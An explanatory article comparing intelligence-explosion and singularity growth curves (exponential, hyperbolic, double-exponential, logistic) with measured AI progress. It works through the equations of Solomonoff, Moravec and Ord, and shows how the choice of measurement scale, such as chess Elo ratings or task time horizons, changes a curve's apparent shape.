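# Intelligence-explosion and singularity curves compared with measured AI progress

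## What an intelligence explosion would be, and how measurements bear on it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI). It would begin once AI systems did so much of the research behind better AI systems that each improvement sped up the next. The underlying process, in which AI systems do part or all of that research, is called recursive self-improvement. For decades the idea of an explosion rested on argument alone. AI companies now use their own models in their research, and independent groups regularly test what new models can do, so people can examine whether progress so far looks like the start of an explosion, steady growth, or growth that will level off.

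### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

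In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good left one step implicit: the process has to repeat, with each system building the next. Repetition alone does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second scores 150, and each later machine adds half as many points as its predecessor added. Every machine is better than the one that built it, but none ever reaches 200. Good's conclusion requires the gains to hold up from one round to the next, or the rounds to get shorter. Whether either happens is a question of fact that his premises don't settle, which is why measurements of AI progress are relevant to his argument.

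### Three meanings of "singularity"

Popular writing often calls the same prospect "the singularity". The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased him as saying that technology was progressing ever faster and seemed to approach some "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied the word to machines more intelligent than humans. He quoted both von Neumann and Good, and wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and later told the radio programme Science Friday that he was keeping to his predicted date of 2045.

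These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". For Vinge it was a point in history past which prediction fails, where "our models must be discarded". In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he explained that he had borrowed the word partly from physics, for a place where the rules change profoundly, and that nothing there need become infinite. Kurzweil (2005), *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, describes the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly, with growth rates extreme enough to look vertical but "still finite".

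In mathematics, a growth formula has a singularity if it goes to infinity at a finite date. For example, if a quantity takes 12 months to double, then 6 months to double again, then 3, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, so the formula gives an infinite value at the end of the second year. Ord is not sure that anyone working on the subject expects this to happen to a real AI system. Researchers who use such formulas typically expect them to stop matching reality some time before that date, and regard them as useful if they fit well until then. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and noted that few people, if any, found infinite progress plausible. He complained that the shared word had led critics to assume that every version involves an infinity, and so to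 dismiss them all as physically impossible.

Mixing the meanings also produces contradictions, because the strong versions of the popular theories conflict, as Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in 2007 in a piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A forecaster who extends a smooth curve of computing progress to the end of the century assumes that smarter-than-human AI will not bend the curve. An intelligence explosion would bend it, and if Vinge was right about prediction, the forecast is worthless once smarter-than-human AI arrives. Capability scores provide little evidence about Vinge's claim, which concerns what people can foresee. They do bear on how fast AI is progressing and on whether progress has so far followed a formula with a mathematical singularity, since such a formula implies that doubling times keep getting shorter in the years before the infinity.

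### The feedback loop today

When a company develops a new AI model, its engineers write the training code, and its researchers test ideas for better training methods in small experiments and keep the ones that work. The company then uses a great deal of computing power for the full-scale training run. AI can help at nearly every stage by writing code, running experiments and suggesting improvements to the training method. The resulting model is better at these jobs, so it contributes more to the next model.

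Parts of this loop already exist. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code being added to its codebase, and could speed up a small training program far more than a skilled person could in a working day. People still chose most of the goals. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously, and says that AI has not reached that point. Ord uses the term for everything from AI that helps a little to AI that does all the work. His broader usage suits measurement better because AI currently provides only partial help.

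AI labour is only one of several inputs that drive AI progress. Another is computing power, or "compute". Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used to run it. With more inference compute, a model can reason for longer about a problem, or a company can run more copies of it at once, including copies that do research. Algorithms, the methods for training and running models, determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Human researchers find these algorithms.

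These inputs have grown quickly without any explosion. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year and that investment in computing hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year. They also estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying these factors gives growth of 11.25 times a year in "effective compute", which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten, stressing that each factor is uncertain. Even so, the calculation shows that rapid progress is weak evidence of feedback, because rising budgets and human ingenuity could produce much of it.

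Feedback can enter through any of these inputs, at different speeds. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that speeds up chip production. The research group expects companies to automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. A software intelligence explosion is one that would continue with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. The main doubt is that ideas need testing and tests use compute, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Anthropic describes a smaller version of the problem, in which human review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code with AI.

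### Growth rates, doubling times and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare successive AI models. Suppose the best model solves 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 problems at the start, 100 after one year, 200 after two and 400 after three. The best score grows at a constant 100% a year, and its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays at 12 months. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential.

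On an ordinary chart this record looks like an acceleration, because the yearly gains are 50, 100 and 200 problems. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 50 to 100 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400, and exponential growth forms a straight line. Kurzweil illustrates how such growth looks on an ordinary chart with a lake where the lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1% of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. He writes of a "knee of the curve" where exponential growth becomes noticeable and then explosive, but the knee is a product of the chart and disappears on a logarithmic scale.

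For an intelligence explosion, progress counts as accelerating only when the growth rate itself rises. If the imaginary score had gone from 50 to 100 in 12 months, to 200 in the next 6 and to 400 in the 3 after that, the line on the logarithmic chart would curve upwards.

The benchmark also has a ceiling of 1,000 problems, so a score of 400 can double only once more, to 800. Scores must eventually flatten out, however fast AI improves. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score close to the maximum, which may be below 100% because some questions contain errors. According to Anthropic, SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real bugs in software projects, went from scores in the low single digits to saturation in two years. On a chart of those scores alone, AI progress would appear to level off only because the test had run out of difficult questions.

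### Three questions that people run together

How fast AI is improving, whether that rate is rising, and whether AI itself is causing the rise are separate questions, and evidence that answers one often doesn't answer the others. For example, Anthropic reports that the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. This shows that progress is fast and has sped up, but not why.

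Progress can accelerate for reasons other than feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and links it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model may speed up progress only temporarily. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a future in which the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration and the seven-month doubling time returns. Even then, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave models able to handle tasks about ten times as long as they otherwise could, a large and lasting gain without an intelligence explosion.

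Conversely, AI may contribute a great deal to research while the growth rate stays flat. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that each improvement to the algorithms takes more work to find than the last. Companies had long offset this by hiring more people and buying more compute. If AI labour only made up for the growing difficulty, a chart of capability would continue along the same straight line and would not reveal the feedback.

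METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR asked whether capability growth had accelerated and, separately, how much of the acceleration came from AI. It concluded that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI was the main reason. The public can check the doubling more easily than the cause because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

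### What people expect, and how to test it

Expectations about the next few years fall into three broad groups. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks an explosion may be close, and calculates that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of a steady exponential. He points to 81 years of computing progress that form a straight line on a logarithmic graph, although in 2005 he also argued that the growth rate of some technologies was itself rising. Genewein and colleagues think current methods could reach their natural limits by the end of the decade, though they do not predict this. Anthropic also describes such a levelling off but considers it unlikely.

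The groups agree more about the distant future than about the near one. Both Ord and Genewein et al. expect real limits to stop even the most explosive growth, so progress would eventually follow an S-curve, which starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. That curve could level off after a twofold improvement or a millionfold one. In practice, the groups disagree about which curve best describes AI progress now and how far progress will continue to follow it.

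To test predictions of an intelligence explosion against measured progress, an analyst has to write down the candidate curves before looking at the data, since otherwise almost any fluctuation can pass for confirmation. The analyst then chooses a scale, because the same progress can be a straight line on one scale and a curve that bends upward on another. Next, the analyst collects measurements, including the length of tasks that models complete, composite scores across many benchmarks, and records of real work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

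An analyst can fit each curve to earlier measurements, check how well it predicts later ones, and work out how much data it would take to tell the curves apart. Past cases of accelerating growth, such as in population and computing, show how often such growth continued and how often it slowed. These methods describe only the shape of the growth, so identifying its cause takes separate evidence. The analyst has to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, then estimate whether that would be enough to keep progress accelerating once budgets and human staff stopped growing.

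## The candidate growth curves and their equations

The candidate growth curves differ mainly in how strongly AI capability affects the speed of further improvement. Let A be some measure of that capability and t be time. The standard formula is

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. At p = 0 capability has no effect on the speed, at p = 1 doubling capability doubles the speed, and at p = 2 it quadruples the speed. Ord explains that economists like this form because one adjustable number covers slowing, steady and accelerating growth. In practice, p depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which takes separate evidence to estimate.

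### Solving the equation

When p = 1, the solution is the exponential

A = A₀ × e^(kt)

where A₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693/k, and it never changes. For any other value of p, the solution is

A = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

If p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A rises as a power of time. A p of 0 gives a straight line, 0.5 gives growth like t², and 0.9 gives growth like t^10. This growth can be fast and can continue forever, but its doubling times keep getting longer, so every exponential eventually overtakes it.

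If p is above 1, then 1 − p is negative, and the bracket shrinks as time passes. Because the power outside the bracket is also negative, A goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero. That happens at

t* = 1 / [(p−1) × k × A₀^(p−1)]

The quantity k × A₀^(p−1) is the growth rate at the start, meaning the speed of improvement divided by the current level. The singularity date is therefore 1 divided by the product of (p − 1) and the initial growth rate. If capability is growing at a rate of 10% a month and p is 1.5, infinity lies 20 months away. If p is 1.1, it lies 100 months away. Written in terms of t*, the curve is hyperbolic:

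A = A₀ × (1 − t/t*)^(−1/(p−1))

Real growth doesn't have to follow the formula exactly for t* to be meaningful. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that if the speed of improvement never falls below k × A^p, with p greater than 1, capability goes to infinity by t* at the latest. If the speed never exceeds k × A^p with p at or below 1, no singularity can occur.

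The growth exponent p also determines how the doubling time changes, with each doubling taking 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. At p = 0.5 each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, at p = 1 they all take the same time, and at p = 2 each takes half as long as the last.

### Doublings that each take 10% less time

If a score takes 4 months to double and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times (4 months, 3.6, 3.24, and so on) form a geometric series that adds up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The curve therefore has a mathematical singularity at 40 months.

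To find the formula, note that the first n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. Rearranging gives 0.9^n = 1 − t/40. After n doublings the score is 2^n times its starting value, and 2 equals 0.9^(−6.58), so

A = A₀ × (1 − t/40)^(−6.58)

This is the hyperbolic curve above with t* = 40 and 1/(p − 1) = 6.58, which makes p about 1.15. The score doubles almost 22 times in the first 36 months and infinitely many times in the four months before t*.

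*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Lifland gave 45% probability to superexponential growth and Jurkovic 40%. They modelled it with this rule, making the first doubling take 4.5 months and each later one 10% less time than the last, so the curve goes to infinity after 45 months.

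*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist, objects that this date does not depend on how capable the systems are at the start. If the starting task length were a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still become infinite on the same day. Every hyperbolic curve has this property, since only the growth rate and p appear in the formula for t*. The critique accepts that such a curve could approximate progress over a short period, and Lifland and Jurkovic did switch to another method once task lengths passed a threshold. Its more damaging objection is that many different curves are "superexponential", so evidence that progress has sped up only weakly supports the 10% rule in particular. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later replaced the forecast and made the median date for fully automated coding roughly three to five years later,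 mainly because it treated the automation of AI research differently.

### A double exponential, an S-curve and a single step

Growth can be superexponential without ever becoming infinite. The best-known example comes from the equation

dA/dt = k × A × log A

The growth rate here is k × log A, which rises with A, but more slowly than any power of A. The solution is A = A₀^(e^(kt)), a double exponential. This curve squares A at regular intervals, so a value of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. The formula only makes sense for A above 1, and the result depends on the unit used for A. Doubling times shrink towards zero, roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long.

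The S-curve, or logistic curve, adds a ceiling K to exponential growth:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

The solution of the logistic equation is A = K / [1 + (K/A₀ − 1) × e^(−kt)]. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of k, and the curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to half of k, and the curve reaches its inflection point, where the yearly gains stop getting larger. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might follow such a curve because the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, and the remaining ones become harder to find.

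An exponential can also step up once, growing at one constant rate until some date and at a higher constant rate afterwards. Its doubling time shortens, but the growth is not superexponential, because any exponential with a still higher rate eventually overtakes it. Someone who sees only the measurements around the step might easily mistake it for the start of a hyperbolic curve. The critique of *AI 2027* raises the possibility that training AI to act as an agent simply moved progress onto a faster exponential. Sandberg describes a precedent in economic history, the economist Robin Hanson's fit of world output to successive exponential modes for hunting, farming and industry, with growth rates that jumped about a hundredfold between modes.

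The table shows how far these curves diverge when they all start at 1 and first double after 4 months. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100, and the stepped exponential switches to a 3-month doubling time at month 12. The double exponential matches the first two doublings of the shrinking-doubling curve, which take 4 and 3.6 months.

| Curve | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
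| Power law, p = 0.5 | 5.0 | 12 | 22 | 26 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100 | 7.7 | 41 | 85 | 92 |
| Exponential | 8 | 64 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Exponential with one step | 8 | 128 | 2,048 | 5,160 |
| Double exponential | 10.3 | 267 | 25,000 | 165,000 |
| Doublings 10% shorter each time | 10.4 | 415 | 3.8 million | infinite |

After a year, the S-curve is only 4% below the exponential, and the double exponential is about 1% below the hyperbolic curve. At month 36, the double exponential and the hyperbolic curve differ by a factor of 150.

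### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) noted that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every four years. Because this progress depended on computer scientists, he reasoned that adding an equal number of artificial researchers would cut the doubling time to two years. Cheaper computing would then make still more artificial researchers affordable. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in self-improving AI.

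His model has two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power per dollar and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Setting a = 0.1733 reproduces the four-year doubling time while c stays at 1. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and the model behaves like the power law with p = 2.

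When R is 1, a year's spending at constant prices buys artificial researchers equivalent to the whole community of human researchers. Solomonoff calculated that the curve would then reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. The date is therefore not very sensitive to spending, since a hundredfold cut makes the wait less than five times as long.

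To put dates on the model, he guessed in 1985 that hardware with the power of a human brain cost 10 million dollars, so 10,000 such machines would cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that to 100 million. Spending 10 million dollars a year would then lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. These dates assumed that someone had by then worked out how to build such machines, which he thought might take far longer.

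Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from knowledge instead of money. He supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, V, by some factor. If people work at a steady pace without help, speed grows exponentially, as it did under Moore's law, the historical trend of regular doublings in computing power. If computers do all the work, V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises to zero, so speed goes to infinity at t = 0.

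The most realistic of Moravec's variants adds the two contributions, so that the growth rate of V is 1 + V, with 1 standing for the human share. For a long time, growth looks like an ordinary exponential. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people, the growth rate is only 10% higher than it was with people alone, but the singularity is only about three and a half of the old doubling times away. A small acceleration is therefore consistent with a singularity soon afterwards on this model. This makes the assumption that every innovation multiplies the others very important. Moravec thought it "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. When he weakened it, most versions still produced a singularity. There was none when speed was merely proportional to knowledge, but there was one when speed grew as the square of knowledge.

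Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the border between these cases. He wrote a growth exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n. Starting from A = 1, with k = 1, the solution is

A = [n/(n − t)]^n

With an exponent of 1 + 1/n, the singularity falls at t = n. That is t = 1 for an exponent of 2, t = 10 for 1.1, and t = 100 for 1.01. The singularity comes later as the exponent approaches 1 and disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. Multiplying A by 1 + log A instead gives a double exponential without a singularity, but squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again.

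Kurzweil preferred the double exponential. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, which gives a plain exponential. He then lets the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially as well, so the growth rate also rises exponentially. As evidence, he cites doubling times for computing power of three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle of the century and one year by 2005.

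Sandberg questions the second step because Kurzweil's resources grow on a fixed schedule, as though new knowledge did not enlarge the economy that pays for computers. If knowledge did feed back into resources, the same equations would have a singularity. Kurzweil also derived the double exponential by valuing a network of n users at n × log n, because each additional user adds a little less to the network's value for everyone else. He also argued that infinite knowledge was hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, but that objection applies only to an actual infinity, which few modellers expect.

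### Ord's condition for a singularity

Ord replaced the power law with an arbitrary formula, dA/dt = f(A), and asked which choices of f lead to infinity at a finite date. At level A, capability rises by a small amount dA in a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The curve has a singularity at t* if the integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero throughout, and it has none if the integral is infinite. For f = k × A^p, the integral gives the date derived earlier when p is above 1 and diverges when p is 1 or less. Jafari and colleagues use the same test, which mathematicians associate with Osgood.

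A small change in the formula can determine whether the integral converges. It diverges for A log A, and also for A log A × log(log A), which produces a triple exponential. Raising the last factor in either formula to any power above 1 makes it converge. For example, A × (log A)² has a singularity even though it grows more slowly than A^1.01 for large A. Its curve is not hyperbolic, so hyperbolic growth is only one of several kinds of growth with a singularity.

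Ord describes a case where real research could fall in the narrow gap that A log A occupies. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. He concedes that duplicated work or ideas that become harder to find could easily push growth out of the gap.

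Because the integral runs to infinity, rapid growth at high levels of capability can make up for weak growth earlier, and weak growth at high levels can offset rapid growth earlier. Without a strong assumption about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can therefore neither confirm nor exclude a singularity. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for one.

### Why the loop itself must get shorter

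Differential equations treat feedback as instantaneous, whereas an AI system has to finish its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. He compares the process to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for listeners to notice, so a continuous formula works well. The steps in AI development may last months or years.

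If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of trips can take place before any given date. Each trip raises capability from A to A + f(A), which is a finite increase, so capability stays finite however quickly f grows. For example, with f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity at t = 1. With one trip per unit of time, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, which is roughly double-exponential growth. Capability also stays finite if the generation time varies but can never fall below some positive minimum.

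A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps in a finite time. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, but times that halve or fall by 10% each generation shrink fast enough. Capability must also grow without limit over infinitely many generations, though the gains can get smaller, as in 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

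Neither condition can compensate for the other. If generation times shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of the trip, no amount of growth per trip leads to a singularity, but if they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, even those dwindling gains lead to one. In Solomonoff's scheme, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last because the artificial researchers run twice as fast. That satisfies both conditions, but only while the loop can keep getting shorter.

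This is why generation time and doubling time need to be measured separately. Doubling time depends on both the length of a trip and the gain from it, so if the gains per trip keep rising, it can fall towards zero even when a trip always takes six months. Shrinking doubling times can therefore show that growth is superexponential, but not that it is heading for a singularity. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

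He gives a simple example of the same gap. Suppose a capability measure grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, and the percentages stand for continuous rates, then

A = e^(0.05t²)

with t in months. This overtakes every exponential, including one that grows at a continuous rate of 100% a month, which it passes after 20 months. Its doublings arrive at about 3.7, 5.3 and 6.5 months, so the second takes less than half as long as the first. That is a much steeper drop than the 10% in the shrinking-doubling example. The later reductions get smaller and smaller, though, and the doubling times never add up to a finite total. The value is finite on every date.

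### Ord's expected phases

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but each quick loop like this improves only a small part of the whole, and would soon stop producing gains if the model itself did not change. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips can take decades.

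A minimum generation time would turn a hyperbolic curve into an exponential one. In the shrinking-doubling example, suppose each doubling is one trip around the loop and no trip can take less than a month. The curve follows its formula for 14 doublings, until about month 31, and then doubles once a month. At month 40, when the original formula reaches infinity, the score is about 8 million times its starting value.

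He therefore finds this sequence plausible if AI takes over its own research and each trip multiplies capability by a constant factor. Progress begins as an exponential driven by human researchers. As AI does more of the work, trips get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so the curve is superexponential for a time. Once research runs at machine speed, progress settles into a much faster exponential. Capability then approaches a ceiling and levels off, forming an S-curve overall. Measurements from different periods of this process could support several of the candidate curves.

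An intelligence explosion could stall far below the theoretical limits of intelligence, because chips and algorithms can only improve so much and a system can only learn so much from the available data. An explosion may also never start. Wiblin (2026), summarizing an interview recorded in July, reports that Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set one off.

### Why modellers use a formula that reaches infinity

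According to Sandberg, some economists reject every exponent except 1 because they think a plausible history of knowledge cannot reach infinity at a finite date, or have been at zero before some finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 breaks the first condition and one below 1 breaks the second, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a simplified formula does not need to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists take them as signs of where the theory stops applying. Solomonoff treated his own result the same way. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold before the predicted date.

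The shrinking-doubling curve can describe growth well for a long time before it fails. If capability has a ceiling a million times its starting level, the curve would reach it just after month 35. This hyperbola might therefore describe most of the first three years well and be inaccurate for only a few of the 40 months, after covering most of the range of capability. If the ceiling were only a hundred times the starting level, the curve would reach it at month 20.

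For this reason, a forecast based on a hyperbola should state the range of capability over which its author expects the curve to hold. Some scales could actually reach infinity. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes would be infinite if the system stopped making them.

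## How the choice of scale changes the shape of a curve

The growth equations describe a quantity A without specifying how to measure it, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. To say whether capability is accelerating, an analyst needs a scale on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement. *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, compares the problem with temperature. Going from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 2 to 3, so we can ask whether a room is warming faster. But 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. "Exponential growth" is a claim about multiples, so it needs a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin.

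AI capability has neither equal units nor an agreed zero. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better. Ord separates two difficulties. The first is that researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Some, such as François Chollet, define it by how efficiently a system learns new skills instead of by what it can already do. The second is that even an agreed ranking of all AI systems would not determine their scores. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and scores of 1, 10, 100 put three systems in the same order, but the first set forms a straight line and the second an exponential.

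The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, has risen in a fairly straight line. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, curves steeply upwards on a linear scale. *General capability* describes the two charts as "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

### Chess ratings and the odds of winning

Chess has the longest record of measured AI progress, and it shows the effect clearly. Players and programs receive Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. If one player is rated d points above another, the ratio of their expected scores, counting a draw as half a win, is

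odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 120 points means odds of about 2 to 1.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) finds that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year between 1957 and 2019. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) gives a similar pace, from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011, and calls the slope "strikingly linear". AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* assumes a straight line for the rating of the best program each year on a Swedish list.

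The same record grows exponentially when measured in odds. A yearly gain of 37.6 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by 1.24, so they double about every 3.2 years. If two programs started level and only one improved at that pace, its odds against the other would be about 9 to 1 after ten years, 76 to 1 after twenty and 660 to 1 after thirty.

Ord considers the odds the more fundamental quantity. In a reply to *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post about AI time horizons, he imagines that each player puts tickets into a hat in proportion to their strength, and one draw decides the game. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse contests. The Elo system takes the logarithm of that strength, multiplies it by 400 and adds a constant, so that its numbers resemble those of an older chess rating system. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential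 growth in strength, and both descriptions are correct.

The scale also affects claims about the returns to computing power. Thompson and colleagues conclude that an exponential increase in computing power produces only a linear improvement, in contrast to the power laws that economists usually assume. In chess, they find that ten times the computing power goes with 242 more Elo points. But 242 points is a fourfold gain in strength, so strength does follow a power law, proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.6. Their warning that progress will slow if computing power grows more slowly holds on both scales.

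They found the same linear pattern outside games, but on scales with limits. A tenfold increase in computing power cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree, and that error cannot fall below zero. It added 43 percentage points to the oil company BP's drilling success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Neither linear trend can continue for long, however much computing power grows.

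A similar ambiguity affects forecasts for AI in general. Genewein and colleagues write that continued exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, "or anything in-between". They are uncertain how much capability the compute will produce, but even someone who knew exactly which tasks every future model could do would have to pick a scale before choosing among those descriptions.

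Odds suit chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as being likely to win. *General capability* notes that this is not true elsewhere. A model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests is not necessarily a thousand times better at programming. Even in chess, the odds become hard to interpret at the top, where the best programs never lose to people and usually draw with one another. Organisers of computer tournaments start games from unbalanced positions to get decisive results.

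*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* applies the chess rating model to tasks by treating a task's length as the strength of an opponent. A model with a two-hour time horizon has 2-to-1 odds of completing a one-hour task, so it completes two-thirds of such tasks. Each doubling of the horizon adds about 120 Elo points, so if the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the rating rises in a straight line.

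### A singularity that comes from the measure

Suppose an AI system fails on 4% of its tasks this year, then on 3%, 2%, 1% and 0% over the next four years. Plotted against time, its failure rate is a straight line. An engineer might instead count the average number of tasks per failure, a standard measure of reliability, which rises from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. The table compares this system with a second one, whose error rate halves every year.

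| Year | Steady fall: error rate | Steady fall: tasks per failure | Halving: error rate | Halving: tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 25 | 4% | 25 |
| 1 | 3% | 33 | 2% | 50 |
| 2 | 2% | 50 | 1% | 100 |
| 3 | 1% | 100 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 4 | 0% | infinite | 0.25% | 400 |

For the first system, tasks per failure after t years equal 100/(4 − t), which is the hyperbolic curve with a growth exponent of 2 and a mathematical singularity at year 4. An analyst who saw only this column could fit a hyperbola and correctly predict an infinite value at year 4, even though the only change that year would be that the system stopped making its last few mistakes.

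The second system's number of tasks per failure grows exponentially, but the percentage of tasks it does correctly goes 96, 98, 99, 99.5 and 99.75, which looks like progress running out.

Ord uses a distinction from physics to describe the first case. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates, whereas the one at the centre remained in any coordinates. They call the first kind a coordinate singularity and the second an essential singularity. An infinite time between failures is a coordinate singularity, because the same system's reliability reaches 100%, a finite value.

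Time horizons could become infinite in a similar way. If an AI system had a fixed 1% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, it would complete half of all 69-hour tasks, so its time horizon would be 69 hours. Cutting the chance to 0.5% would double the time horizon to 138 hours, and cutting it by another half a percentage point, to zero, would make the time horizon infinite. This model is only approximate because real systems sometimes recover from mistakes.

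According to Ord, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of professional computer work that METR tests. The system might still lack creativity, continual learning, or the ability to learn from a few examples. Other systems might solve much harder computer problems with far less compute. He also doubts that such a measure would drive an intelligence explosion, because it tracks how long a system can work, which is weak evidence of how fast it can build its successor.

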